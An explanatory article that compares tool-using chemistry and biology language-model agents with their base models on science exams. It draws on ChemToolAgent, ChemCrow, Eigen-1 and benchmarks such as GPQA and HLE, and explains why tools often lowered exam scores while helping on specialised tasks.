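# Evaluating tool-using language model agents on chemistry and biology exams

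## What is compared: agents, base models and science exams

A large language model answers an exam question by writing text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. On its own, it can use only the question and what it learned in training. Developers can place the model inside a program that lets it run code, search the web, call chemistry or biology software and revise its answer over many steps. To test whether the program helps, they commonly give the model the same science exam with and without it, often at graduate level, and compare the scores.

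The base model is the language model answering by itself. The workflow is the program around it, and the model, workflow and tools together make an agent. The gain is the agent's accuracy minus the comparison model's accuracy, in percentage points, and it can be negative. In *Molecular LLM Agents*, a survey of chemistry systems, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that builders use the word "agent" for systems with very different tools, memory and human oversight, which makes the systems hard to compare. Their scale runs from fixed workflows that assist a chemist to systems that set their own research agenda. An agent taking an exam belongs in the lower half of that scale because it acts only on a computer.

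### One exam question, answered twice

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *SciBench*, took a problem from a physical chemistry textbook. A black body at 298 K radiates at 450 nm (blue light) and at 700 nm (red light), and the student has to find the ratio of the two energy outputs. Planck's law gives

ρ(λ₁) / ρ(λ₂) = (λ₂/λ₁)⁵ × (e^(hc/λ₂kT) − 1) / (e^(hc/λ₁kT) − 1)

where λ₁ is 450 nm, λ₂ is 700 nm, T is the temperature and h, c and k are physical constants. The answer is 2.10 × 10⁻¹⁶. GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, started from the right formula, slipped in the arithmetic and arrived at 4.39 × 10⁻¹⁶. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4 write a Python program for the numerical part. Python does not slip in arithmetic, but this time the model put λ₁ in the numerator of a fraction where it belonged in the denominator, and the result was 3.95 × 10³³.

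An examiner using the answer key would mark both responses wrong, so the gain on this question is zero. The tool removed one error, but the response that used it contained a different one. A single problem picked as an illustration cannot show that Python makes a model worse at algebra. Across their whole test, however, Wang and colleagues did find that prompting models to use tools could weaken other skills.

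Most agents make a series of tool calls rather than writing a single program. A tool call is a request from the model to outside software, such as a search engine, a Python interpreter or a reaction predictor, whose output goes back to the model. Agents usually use the ReAct loop, which repeats thought, action and observation until the model gives an answer. In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) describe how this works in their agent ChemCrow. The model writes a thought about where the task stands, then the name of a tool and an input for it. Text generation pauses while the program runs the tool and inserts the result under the heading "Observation". The model then writes its next thought.

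In *ChemToolAgent*, Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) built a chemistry agent of that name with 29 tools. In one example, the agent had to determine what remains in measurable amounts after 1.0 g of rubidium reacts with 1.0 g of bromine. It called Python, which correctly returned 0.0117 moles of rubidium and 0.0063 moles of bromine. Two rubidium atoms react with one bromine molecule, so the rubidium uses up 0.00585 moles of bromine and leaves a little over. The model wrote down 0.00585 and noted that it was less than the amount available, but concluded that the bromine would run out first. It chose "RbBr and Rb only" instead of the correct option, "RbBr and Br₂ only".

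Retrieval, which means fetching passages from the web or a document collection and placing them in the model's input, can fail in a simpler way. The same agent was asked which of fluorine, silicon, oxygen and calcium has the lowest electron affinity. It ran a web search and copied silicon from the search service's summary, but the correct answer was calcium.

### What a workflow can add

The simplest thing a tool can add is accurate calculation. Bran and colleagues note that GPT-4 could not reliably multiply 12,345 by 98,765, which a calculator can do. When a calculator raises a model's score, the model could already set up the right calculation but could not reliably carry it out.

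A model may also lack the facts a question requires. Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, asked several models for synthesis procedures for seven common compounds. Every model without web access got ibuprofen wrong, and only a GPT-4 system with a search module reached a passing mark. On ethyl acetate and benzoic acid, the search module did worse than some of the plain models, possibly because those compounds are so widespread. The agent also needs access to a source that contains the fact. Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025), in *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, found that an agent searching the scientific literature did not overcome models' weakness on knowledge-heavy chemistry questions. They think this is likely because the missing facts are in specialised databases such as PubChem,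 which the agent could not open.

Some tools make specialised predictions, such as the product of a reaction, a molecule's toxicity or a route to a target compound. The skill is largely in the tool, often a separately trained neural network, while the language model chooses the tool and gives it the right input. Bran and colleagues acknowledge that a chemist with access to ChemCrow's tools could use them one by one, likely with the same result. How much a tool adds also changes as language models improve. Early chemistry agents needed a tool to convert SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of characters, into a standard chemical name. Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025), in *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, found that models trained to reason at length can now do this without help.

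A workflow can also attempt a question more than once. Pass@1 is the share of questions answered correctly in one attempt, and pass@5 is the share answered correctly in at least one of five. A model with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of at least one success in five. *Eigen-Agent* (2025) reports that a multi-agent system scored 48.3% at pass@1 and 61.7% at pass@5 on the same 149 questions. Anyone using the system on a real problem would still have to work out which of the five answers to believe. Some workflows generate several candidate answers internally and submit one, which counts as pass@1 and may use as much computation as several attempts.

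ChemCrow sent its synthesis procedures to a robotic laboratory platform, which returned errors such as "not enough solvent", and adjusted the quantities until the platform accepted the procedures. An agent taking an exam gets no such feedback. It can rerun a calculation or look up a source, but for much of the reasoning, the model has to find its own mistakes.

Most published agents combine several of these, so the overall gain reflects their combined effect. Researchers usually separate the effects with an ablation, in which they remove one component and run the test again. An agent with web access may also score higher without using any chemistry, by finding the test question, its source or its answer while searching. Researchers call this search-time contamination.

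### The exams

| Exam | Questions | Level | Format | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Chemistry | 70 | High school and college | Multiple choice, up to ten options | 10–25% |
| SciBench, chemistry part | 223 | College | A number | Near zero |
| GPQA | 448 | Graduate | Four options | 25% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198, of which 93 chemistry | Graduate | Four options | 25% |
| ChemBench | 2,788 | Undergraduate and graduate | 2,544 multiple choice, 244 open | Varies by question |
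| SuperGPQA | 26,529 | Graduate | 9.67 options on average | About 10% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | 2,500 | Graduate and specialist | 24% multiple choice, the rest short exact answers | Below 5% |
| HLE Bio/Chem Gold | 149 | Graduate and specialist | Selected from HLE | Depends on the mix |

MMLU is a general-knowledge test across many subjects. Yu and colleagues built the 70-question chemistry version from two corrected editions and removed the questions that every model answered correctly in trial runs, so scores on it are lower than on the original. The SciBench problems come from university textbooks and require a numerical answer, so a calculator is most likely to help with these.

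Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote GPQA's questions to be hard to answer by searching the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people with or pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field scored 65% on the full set of 448 questions, or 74% excluding questions they judged flawed in retrospect. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, with more than half an hour of unrestricted web access on average. The Diamond subset keeps only the questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts missed. The 65% therefore cannot be the validators' score on Diamond, though some researchers quote it as the expert score there, as in *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents.

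ChemBench, from Mirza and colleagues, covers undergraduate and graduate chemistry and can test any system that returns text, including agents. Nineteen chemists answered questions from a 236-question subset and could use web search on part of it. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored almost twice as high as the best chemist. *SuperGPQA* (2025) is the broadest of the group, covering 285 disciplines. Experts chose source problems, largely from textbooks and websites, and students turned them into multiple-choice questions. About 42% of the questions involve calculation.

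*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, the company Scale AI and nearly 1,000 contributors, described HLE in *Nature* in January 2026. Chemistry makes up 7% of the questions, and biology and medicine make up 11%. Contributors had to try each question on leading models, and the organisers rejected those the models could answer. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for human review and eventually the 2,500 public questions. As the organisers acknowledge, scores are low partly because of this selection. HLE Bio/Chem Gold is a smaller set that experts and AI tools checked because HLE's answer key contained errors.

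Leading models can quickly reach near-perfect scores on exams of this kind, which the research group Epoch AI calls "saturation". MMLU has reached that point, with leading models above 90% according to the HLE organisers. GPQA was close in 2025, when Grok-4 scored 87.7% and o3-pro 84.5%, according to *MolProphecy*, a paper on predicting molecular properties. Several generations of models have followed, so GPQA scores can have little room left to rise. The best published scores for SuperGPQA and HLE are too old to show whether those exams are now saturated. The SuperGPQA score, 61.82%, is from early 2025, and the *Nature* table for HLE stops at GPT-5, with 25.3%. By November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis was comparing new models on a version of HLE called HLE-Diamond, and its two key science tests covered agentic research workflows and physics reasoning (*OpenAI has the #2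 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

Saturation matters especially when measuring agents, because their scores are compared with the base model's. If the base model already scores 90%, the agent can gain at most 10 points, and some of those points may depend on questions whose official answer is wrong.

### ChemCrow, Coscientist and the turn to exams

The first well-known chemistry agents were evaluated on much smaller tests. ChemCrow gave 18 tools to GPT-4, and Bran and colleagues worked with expert chemists to devise 14 tasks, such as planning a drug synthesis or explaining a reaction mechanism. Four chemists compared ChemCrow's responses with those of GPT-4 without tools, grading each response on its chemistry, its reasoning and how fully it completed the task. To hide which system wrote each response, Bran and colleagues shuffled the order and added a summarising step that removed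 ChemCrow's recognisable ReAct style.

The chemists clearly preferred ChemCrow. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* (Ramos, Collison and White, 2024) reports an accuracy score of 9.24 out of 10 for ChemCrow and 4.79 for GPT-4. The two scored about the same on quality of reasoning, as expected, since the same model does the reasoning in both. GPT-4 did better on some of the easier tasks, including the synthesis of paracetamol, which it could probably recall from its training.

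Bran and colleagues also tried EvaluatorGPT, a language model that judges whether a response is correct. It graded plain GPT-4 higher than ChemCrow. For one catalyst, GPT-4 proposed a long synthesis that did not lead to the target molecule, while ChemCrow proposed a single workable step. EvaluatorGPT still gave GPT-4 the higher grade and praised its "deep understanding of organic synthesis". ChemCrow's answers also varied between runs. In five runs of one task, it predicted the right products every time, but in two of the runs it misread one of the products.

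Coscientist, the system that Boiko and colleagues built around GPT-4, could search the web, read documentation, run Python and operate laboratory equipment. They demonstrated it on six tasks, including planning the synthesis of known compounds, controlling a liquid-handling robot and optimising a reaction from earlier data. They scored each synthesis procedure from 1 to 5, counted anything below 3 as a failure, and acknowledged that the scoring was "inherently subjective".

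These demonstrations were impressive, and they may be more useful to a laboratory than any exam. But they are weak evidence of how an agent will do on new tasks, because its builders helped choose the tasks and there were only 14 or six of them. Yu and colleagues raised this objection in 2024 and tested tool-using agents on 386 exam questions from MMLU, SciBench and GPQA, as well as 700 specialised problems about molecules and reactions.

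Exams covered a broad range of material, had a fixed answer key and could be marked without a panel of chemists. For multiple choice, a program only has to match a letter. Short answers need some judgement, so HLE uses OpenAI's o3-mini to decide whether a response matches the key, allowing for equivalent forms such as a decimal and a fraction. This is easier than grading whether a response addressed the task and whether its reasoning was sound, as EvaluatorGPT did. But exams leave out much of what the early agents were built to do. For example, a multiple-choice question cannot test whether an agent can get a robot to make an insect repellent, as ChemCrow did.

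### Who relies on the comparison

Builders of agents use the gain over the base model to argue that their design works. Buyers need it to decide whether to pay for a workflow that makes dozens of tool calls, when a newer or cheaper model might reach the same score alone. Prices change quickly enough to affect that decision. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis placed GPT-6.2 Sol level with the older GPT-6 Astra on its general index, at about 15% of the cost per task.

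AI developers and governments have a different interest, since a system that is better at chemistry and biology may also be more useful to someone who wants to do harm. Mirza and colleagues cite fears about chemical weapons design among the reasons for testing models systematically, and the HLE organisers offer their exam to policymakers as a common reference point for discussing risks and governance. However, HLE's rules prohibit questions related to weapons of mass destruction, so the exam can provide at most indirect evidence of hazard.

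Suppose an agent scores 50% on a science exam and its base model scores 30%. The significance of the 20-point difference depends on its cause. If it came from a calculator, a buyer can get the same improvement cheaply. If the agent had five attempts and the base model had one, the buyer is paying for repetition. If the agent found the answers on a website, an official worried about weapons learns very little about what it can do.

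## Chemistry tools: large gains on specialised tasks, mixed results on exam questions

ChemToolAgent, the agent that misjudged the rubidium and bromine, did far better than its base model alone on some specialised chemistry tasks, but usually did worse on exam questions. On several of the specialised tasks, which involved molecules and reactions, the tools raised GPT-4o's score from 12% or less to 70% or more. Yu and colleagues published the study in 2024 and revised it in 2025, and its two base models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old. Its scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the contrast between the two kinds of question needs explaining.

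ChemToolAgent runs the ReAct loop. Of its 29 tools, 23 deal with molecules. They convert between notations, look up compounds in PubChem, count atoms, or predict properties such as toxicity. Two more handle reactions, one predicting the product and the other suggesting starting materials. The remaining four are a Python interpreter, a web search, a Wikipedia search and AiExpert, which lets the agent put a question to its own base model when no other tool fits. Yu and colleagues built 16 of the tools from scratch and improved six from ChemCrow.

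The specialised problems were 700 questions from the SMolInstruct dataset, 50 from each of its 14 tasks. The exam questions came from the chemistry parts of MMLU (70 questions), SciBench (223) and GPQA Diamond (93). The base models had to reason step by step before answering. Each exam score is an average over three runs.

### Specialised tasks

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on nine of the 14 tasks, with GPT-4o as the base model. The last column shows results for a specialist model, which is software built for that kind of task without a large language model. An IUPAC name is a molecule's systematic chemical name.

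| Task | GPT-4o alone | ChemCrow | ChemToolAgent | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMILES to formula | 8 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| IUPAC name to formula | 12 | 18 | 100 | 96 |
| IUPAC name to SMILES | 0 | 10 | 64 | 68 |
| SMILES to IUPAC name | 0 | 2 | 70 | 54 |
| Toxicity (yes or no) | 36 | 62 | 82 | 90 |
| Side effects (yes or no) | 44 | 36 | 70 | 70 |
| HIV inhibition (yes or no) | 86 | 74 | 94 | 94 |
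| Product of a reaction | 12 | 72 | 78 | 78 |
| Starting materials for a product | 0 | 8 | 42 | 42 |

GPT-4o alone could do almost none of the conversions, and it did worse than chance on toxicity and side effects. Some of these tasks have a fixed procedure that software can follow without error, such as finding a molecule's formula by counting the atoms in its SMILES string. Predicting a drug's side effects has no such procedure, and the tools for that kind of task are neural networks, which are often wrong.

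ChemToolAgent and the specialist model have identical scores on five of the tasks, as one would expect if the language model does little more than pick the right tool and copy its result. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude also made little difference. The agent scored 80% on reaction products and still scored 42% on starting materials. The tool-use records are consistent with this explanation, since on most of the 14 tasks the agent went straight to the tool designed for the task.

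Some of the test questions may have been in the tools' training data. Yu and colleagues trained eight of the predictors themselves and kept the test questions out. The two reaction tools run on an IBM service whose training data they could not inspect. However, the same type of model scores about as well when researchers retrain it without the test questions, so any leak is probably small. The name conversion tool searches chemical databases as well as using a neural network. The agent may therefore be looking up some of the names, which is perfectly good for a working chemist's purposes but would explain how it beat the specialist model by 16 points.

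Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ChemHTS*, found that a second tool can add very little. They tested whether models could produce a molecule's SMILES string from a written description, using 100 descriptions. GPT-4o alone got 1% exactly right. ChemDFM, a language model trained on chemistry, got 32% by itself, and a GPT-4o agent that could call ChemDFM got 35%. With a name-conversion tool as well, the agent got 34%. It reached 38% only after they used another 100 examples to find the best way of combining the tools. Most of the improvement over GPT-4o therefore came from access to ChemDFM.

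### Exam questions

On the exams, the same 29 tools produced these percentages:

| Exam | Base model | Alone | ChemCrow | ChemToolAgent | Gain from ChemToolAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Chemistry | GPT-4o | 80.5 | 43.3 | 71.0 | −9.5 |
| MMLU-Chemistry | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.7 | 68.6 | 70.0 | −6.7 |
| SciBench, chemistry | GPT-4o | 60.7 | 52.5 | 60.1 | −0.6 |
| SciBench, chemistry | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7 | 56.1 | 65.9 | +5.2 |
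| GPQA Diamond, chemistry | GPT-4o | 40.5 | 27.5 | 33.8 | −6.7 |
| GPQA Diamond, chemistry | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.3 | 35.2 | 45.9 | −6.4 |

ChemToolAgent scored lower than its base model in five of the six comparisons. Its losses on GPQA were about six questions out of 93, so their exact size is uncertain, but the direction is fairly consistent. ChemCrow, which expert chemists had clearly preferred to plain GPT-4 on its own 14 tasks, scored lower than the base model in all six. With GPT-4o it scored 27.5% on GPQA, where guessing would score 25%. ChemCrow did poorly partly because several of its tools no longer worked properly by the time of the study, and its web search often cut off long results before the important part.

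The only clear gain from tools was Claude's on SciBench, where every answer is a number. Yu and colleagues attribute it to frequent use of Python. GPT-4o had the same interpreter and questions but gained nothing overall. The gap was wider on problems from one of SciBench's four source textbooks, where Claude's score rose by 11.1 points with tools and GPT-4o's fell by 7.1. Access to Python evidently doesn't guarantee a gain, even on calculation problems.

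Access to chemical databases didn't improve exam scores either. Mirza and colleagues had suspected that their literature-searching agent did poorly on knowledge questions because it couldn't access PubChem. ChemToolAgent can, but on MMLU-Chemistry it mostly used Python and web search. Few exam questions can be answered by looking up a single compound in a database.

### How the answers went wrong

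One MMLU question gives the carbon-13 chemical shifts of benzene and chloroform as 128.4 and 77.2 parts per million, and asks for the difference between their frequencies on a 600 MHz spectrometer. A chemical shift expresses a signal's position relative to the operating frequency, so parts per million multiplied by megahertz gives hertz. ChemToolAgent explained this correctly, wrote a few lines of Python and got

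(128.4 − 77.2) × 600 = 30,720 Hz

It chose the option "30.7 kHz". The multiplication is right, but the 600 MHz in a spectrometer's name is the frequency for hydrogen nuclei. Carbon-13 nuclei resonate at about a quarter of that, roughly 151 MHz, so the calculation should have been

(128.4 − 77.2) × 151 ≈ 7,730 Hz

which matches the option "7.73 kHz". The agent had overlooked the words "carbon-13" when it chose the frequency. Python ran without an error message, and the result matched one of the ten options exactly, so nothing in the observation gave the model a reason to look again.

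On the question about the lowest electron affinity, the agent picked silicon instead of calcium because it accepted an incorrect search summary. Its first thought stated that electron affinity generally increases across a row of the periodic table and decreases down a column. This rule gives the correct answer, since calcium is the furthest left and the furthest down of the four options. To check, the agent typed the whole question into the web search. The summary it got back put silicon lowest, at 134.06 kJ/mol. That value is about right for silicon, and oxygen and fluorine are higher, at about 141 and 328 kJ/mol, but calcium's value is only about 2. The agent accepted the summary without looking up the other three values or detecting that it contradicted the rule.

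Other answers failed at steps where a tool could have helped but the agent didn't call one. A question about a mixture of two solvents, DMSO and acetonitrile, asks for the ratio of their concentrations when their hydrogen signals have intensities in the ratio 1:3. The agent used a name-conversion tool to get both structures and correctly counted six hydrogens in one and three in the other. It set up the right equation,

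(6 × [DMSO]) / (3 × [acetonitrile]) = 1/3

and then solved it in its head as 1:9. The answer is 1:6. On a question about optical isomerism, the agent made no tool calls at all. It wrote that tetrahedral complexes can show this kind of isomerism, then chose the option that said they never do.

A chemistry expert and two doctoral students reviewed the GPT-4o agent's failures on SMolInstruct and MMLU-Chemistry. They counted 102 errors on the specialised tasks, and over 99% were tool errors, mostly wrong predictions from the neural networks. At least one of the 102 is debatable. The agent was asked whether a certain compound was a hazardous substance with documented toxicity. It found PubChem's entry for the drug paricalcitol, which lists it as fatal if swallowed, and answered yes, but the answer in the key was no.

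Over 90% of the 64 errors on MMLU-Chemistry were reasoning errors, such as misapplied chemistry, overlooked information or a final choice that contradicted the analysis. In each of these, the overall method was sound and the mistake came at an intermediate step.

These counts describe how the agent fails, but they don't show that the tools caused the failures, because the reviewers classified only the agent's wrong answers. GPT-4o alone also got about a fifth of the MMLU questions wrong, and a similar review might have found the same kinds of mistake there. The evidence that the tools did harm is that the agent scored lower than GPT-4o alone.

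### Two hypotheses and five worked examples

Yu and colleagues offer two hypotheses for the lower exam scores. The first is that a model inside an agent has to interpret the question, choose tools, format their inputs and read their outputs, all within a longer and messier text than a direct answer would need, and this could interfere with its reasoning about the chemistry. The second is that tool outputs may mislead the model, either because they are wrong or because they conflict with the model's existing knowledge.

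The electron-affinity answer is a clear case of a misleading output. Misleading output can't explain the error on the isomerism question, where no tool returned anything, or on the solvent question, where every output was correct. Overload could explain both, although a model without tools can also make an algebra mistake. No experiment in the study separates the two explanations.

One experiment shows that the loss is avoidable. Yu and colleagues put five worked examples into the prompt before each MMLU question. The base models saw step-by-step solutions, while the agent saw solutions to exam questions that also demonstrated when and how to call tools. The examples barely affected the base models, with GPT-4o going from 80.5% to 79.0% and Claude from 76.7% to 78.6%. The GPT-4o agent improved from 71.0% to 75.7%, which narrowed its deficit to the base model from 9.5 to 3.3 percentage points.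 The Claude agent rose from 70.0% to 82.9%, the best score of any system on this exam.

With examples, Claude's loss of 6.7 points from using tools became a gain of 4.3 on the same questions with the same tools. Yu and colleagues think the examples guide the model's reasoning and tool use and may reduce the overload. A simpler explanation is that the agent needed to be shown how to use its tools on exam questions, where the right tool is much less obvious than it is for a task like name conversion. The finding that tools lowered the scores therefore applies to agents that got no examples. Yu and colleagues report this test only for MMLU-Chemistry, so examples might also have reduced or reversed the losses on GPQA.

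The size of the loss also depends on how the questions were selected. MMLU-Chemistry leaves out questions that every model answered correctly in trial runs. The agent and the base model tied on those questions, so removing them widens the gap between their scores. If, for example, Yu and colleagues had removed 70 such questions, as many as they kept, and every model still answered them correctly, restoring them would give GPT-4o a score of about 90% and its agent about 85.5%. The loss would be under 5 points instead of 9.5. The agent would still score lower, however, and losses were of similar size on the GPQA set, which included all 93 chemistry questions from the Diamond subset.

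### Matching the tools to the questions

*Task Alignment Outweighs Framework Choice in Scientific LLM Agents* (2025) tested how much the type of workflow matters, using Corral, a set of four simulated research environments covering molecular dynamics, machine learning, catalysis and spectroscopy. The agents used either a ReAct loop or structured tool calling, in which the model requests tools through a fixed format rather than in running text. This choice had little effect on success, which depended on how well the available tools fitted the task. The researchers measured this fit by converting the text of both into lists of numbers and comparing them. A better workflow could not make up for missing tools when the fit was poor, and it could add effort without any benefit when the base model already knew enough.

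That last finding applies to ChemToolAgent on many exam questions. GPT-4o already answered four-fifths of the MMLU questions correctly without tools. The tools best matched to chemistry, such as the reaction predictors, were rarely relevant to MMLU questions.

Tools can also raise scores on exam-style questions when they perform the computations the questions require. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) consists of multiple-choice questions whose answers depend on running PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water and minerals. Access to the program raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 42.0% to about 83%. For *SciAgentGym*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026) took questions from GPQA and four other collections, identified the kinds of computation involved, and built 1,780 tools to do them. GPT-5 completed 32.3% of the resulting tasks without tools and 41.3% with them, while Claude Sonnet 4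 went from 22.4% to 35.9%.

These gains are weak evidence of how often a tool helps on an ordinary exam question, because Shen and colleagues also selected the tasks. They discarded tasks on which four leading models averaged more than 50%, then kept only those that could be solved from start to finish inside their environment. Questions that need a clever argument but no software were unlikely to pass both filters, so the selection favours tools, although it is a fair way to build a test of tool use.

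The Corral group has since published a much larger study. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times across eight domains, with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B as base models and the same two types of workflow. They wanted to know how much of an agent's success comes from the model and how much from the workflow. To measure the models separately, they wrote short questions for each domain, some testing knowledge and some testing reasoning, and had every model answer them. They then estimated each model's ability from the formula

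P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance.

Next they used these abilities, along with the task's domain and breadth, the workflow and the length of the tool descriptions, to predict whether an agent would succeed. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation that the statistical model explained, the task's domain and breadth together for 30.1%, and the workflow for 1.5%.

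The 1.5% covers only the difference between ReAct and structured tool calling. It does not measure the contribution of tools, because both workflows had the same ones. The shares also depend on the choice of models and workflows. The three models differ widely in ability, while the two workflows are similar, and including a multi-agent system or repeated attempts might have given the workflow a larger share.

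Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents short, medium or long descriptions of the same tools, and the length accounted for only 0.1% of the explained variation. If extra text in the prompt were enough to overload a model, the long descriptions should have noticeably lowered performance. Switching between choosing tools and doing chemistry could still hurt performance. The result doesn't rule this out, because every agent in the study had to switch.

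### Newer models

The base models in ChemToolAgent were not reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) partly update its results in *AlphaDiana*, which tests three 2026 reasoning models (Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma-4-31B and Kimi-K2.6) alone and inside three general-purpose workflows (OpenClaw, ZeroClaw and OpenCode). Its five exams include all of GPQA Diamond, nearly half of which is chemistry. The workflows don't come with ChemToolAgent's chemistry software, so the comparison tests whether the exam losses persist in newer agents generally.

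All three workflows lowered Qwen's score on all five exams. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen alone solved 159 of the 198 questions, and with each workflow it got more of those 159 wrong than it gained from the other 39. In contrast, the ZeroClaw workflow raised Gemma's score on all five exams. Workflows can therefore still lower the scores of models with stronger reasoning, but the effect depends on which model is paired with which workflow.

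Zhou and colleagues also ran an approximate test of the overload hypothesis. They kept each workflow's loop but removed the tool descriptions and the accompanying instructions, which should have raised scores if the tools were a burden. They tried this with two models on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics competition, giving four comparisons for each workflow. The average score rose in three of the four comparisons with OpenCode and fell in three of the four with ZeroClaw. Overload may therefore be a real problem in OpenCode, while ZeroClaw's tools seem to help more than they distract. Because the test changes the prompt and the tools at the same time, its results don't show which of the two was responsible.

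Tools still greatly improve results on specialised chemistry tasks. In *Crucible*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 14 recent models on tasks that use chemical software. All of them did much better with tools, and the best scored 0.545 out of 1, against 0.239 without them. In *MolDesignBench* (2026), which tests how well agents design molecules to a specification, tools helped every group of agents, but the best succeeded on only 38% of the tasks that asked for a new molecule. Language models trained specially on chemistry gained the least, because they rarely called the tools. GPT-5.5, a general model, also often made too few tool calls to solve multi-step problems, according to *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026).

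Evidence conflicts on whether models still need tools for name conversion, the task where ChemToolAgent made its largest gains. Runcie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, without tools, wrote correct IUPAC names for 35–44% of molecules at its highest reasoning settings, on a task where earlier models had scored near zero. *Chem-R* (2025) reports 1% for the same model. Part of the gap may come from marking, because *Chem-R* required an exact match to the reference name, and a molecule can have more than one acceptable name. But *SpecMol* (2025) converted each name back into a structure and compared the structures, which allows for alternative names, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash still got 6% or less.

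The results probably also depend on which molecules are tested. Runcie and colleagues noticed that success depended on the parts a molecule contains, and fused rings, in which two rings share a side, may be especially hard to name. A reasoning model can name some molecules unaided, but these results suggest that a chemist with a varied list would still want the conversion tool.

A tool may be worth using even when a model can do the task without it. The blogger cwagen argues in *Tool Use and "AI Scientists"* that asking a large language model to make routine property predictions is like doing long multiplication by hand, which is possible but slow and expensive. Claude can now predict NMR shifts about as accurately as some widely used commercial programs, yet a small dedicated predictor can do this at a fraction of the cost and is easier to improve with new data. Simulations can also show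 an agent that a molecule it favours is too big for its target. The blogger builds chemistry simulation tools for a living and admits to being biased, but the point about cost is sound. An exam that counts only correct answers would show no gain from a tool that produced the same answers more cheaply.

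## Retrieval and cooperating agents on graduate-level questions

Chemistry software mostly lowered ChemToolAgent's exam scores. Researchers have reported much larger gains from workflows that give several copies of a model passages from scientific papers and have them criticise and rewrite one another's answers. *Eigen-1* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, which runs on the open model DeepSeek-V3.1. The system scored 48.3% on HLE Bio/Chem Gold, against 34.9% for SciMaster, an earlier multi-agent system, 30.2% for Grok-4 and 22.8% for GPT-5. A version of the paper published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, titled *Eigen-Agent*, reports the same score.

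DeepSeek-V3.1 by itself scored 13.4%, so Eigen-1 gained 34.9 points over its base model, much more than its 13.4-point lead over SciMaster. (The gain happens to equal SciMaster's score, and the lead DeepSeek's.) The gain measures everything the workflow adds to DeepSeek. SciMaster also ran on DeepSeek-V3.1 in this comparison, so the lead measures only how much better Eigen-1's workflow did than SciMaster's.

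### From five drafts to one answer

Eigen-1 arrives at its answer in five steps:

1. Five proposers, which are separate runs of the model, each write a solution. They can search the web and run Python.
2. A corrector revises each solution without seeing the other four.
3. For the refinement step, the program takes each solution in turn as the "anchor" and shows the model the other four as the work of fellow students. The model looks for missing steps, wrong calculations and weak methods in the anchor, and borrows from the other solutions only to repair these. This produces five refined solutions.
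4. An evaluator marks each refined solution from 0 to 5 on logic, answer and explanation. Any solution that scores too low goes back to the corrector with a suggestion, and the evaluator then marks the new version. This continues until every solution passes or the program reaches its limit on rounds.
5. A ranker compares the solutions and submits one.

The pass mark in step 4 is 3, on the weighted score

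q = 0.2 × logic + 0.6 × answer + 0.2 × explanation

A solution with full marks for its answer passes even with zero for everything else, since 0.6 × 5 = 3, but one with full marks for logic and explanation and only 1 for its answer scores 2.6 and goes back for repair. The evaluator is given the question and the solution but not the answer key, so its mark for the answer is only a model's estimate of whether the answer is right.

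On one HLE question, refinement produced the correct answer by combining points from two drafts. Entomologists have 500,000 photographs of pollinators on goldenrod, and want to identify every pollinator and count the flowers each one fed on. The options are manual work, which takes 410 hours, and several neural networks, each listed with the hours needed to train and run it. One draft gave a network that takes 139.8 hours as the fastest, although another takes 49.8. A different draft included the objection that all the networks classify whole images, so they can't pick out several insects or count flowers. In the refinement step, the model corrected the first draft's comparison of hours, then used the other draft's objection to rule out the networks and chose manual work.

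Refinement can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. A question about plant immunity gives the results of three experiments on four wheat proteins and asks how the proteins are related. Two of them, AKP1 and RIB3, respond to a certain peptide only when both are present. In an early draft, the model correctly concluded that RIB3 is AKP1's co-receptor and that a third protein, KIB1, acts after RIB3. During refinement, it inferred from KIB1's strong interaction with the fourth protein, YKL23, that YKL23 acts before KIB1, but the strength of an interaction doesn't show which protein acts first. The new answer was consistent with the model's faulty argument, and the evaluator accepted it.

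### Adding papers while the model reasons

Each search in a ReAct loop interrupts the model's reasoning. Tang and colleagues call the extra steps and tokens this takes a "tool tax". One of their examples requires a population's effective size Nₑ (roughly, the number of individuals that breed), given its genetic diversity θ and mutation rate μ. The correct relation is

θ = 4Nₑμ

Without retrieval, a model confidently gave the formula θ = 2Nₑμ, which doubles the estimated population size. With an ordinary search, it found the right formula but did not use it in the calculation.

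Eigen-1 is designed to avoid this interruption. As the reasoning appears, a monitor (the small model GPT-4.1-mini) checks overlapping pieces of 512 characters to see whether each needs outside information. If one does, a querier writes a short search query, a search program fetches up to three passages, and an injector condenses them into a note. Eigen-1 adds the note to the reasoning with an opening such as "Wait a minute", as if the model had just looked the fact up, and the model continues from there. On average, this happened 3.6 times per 10,000 characters, and each note added about 176 tokens.

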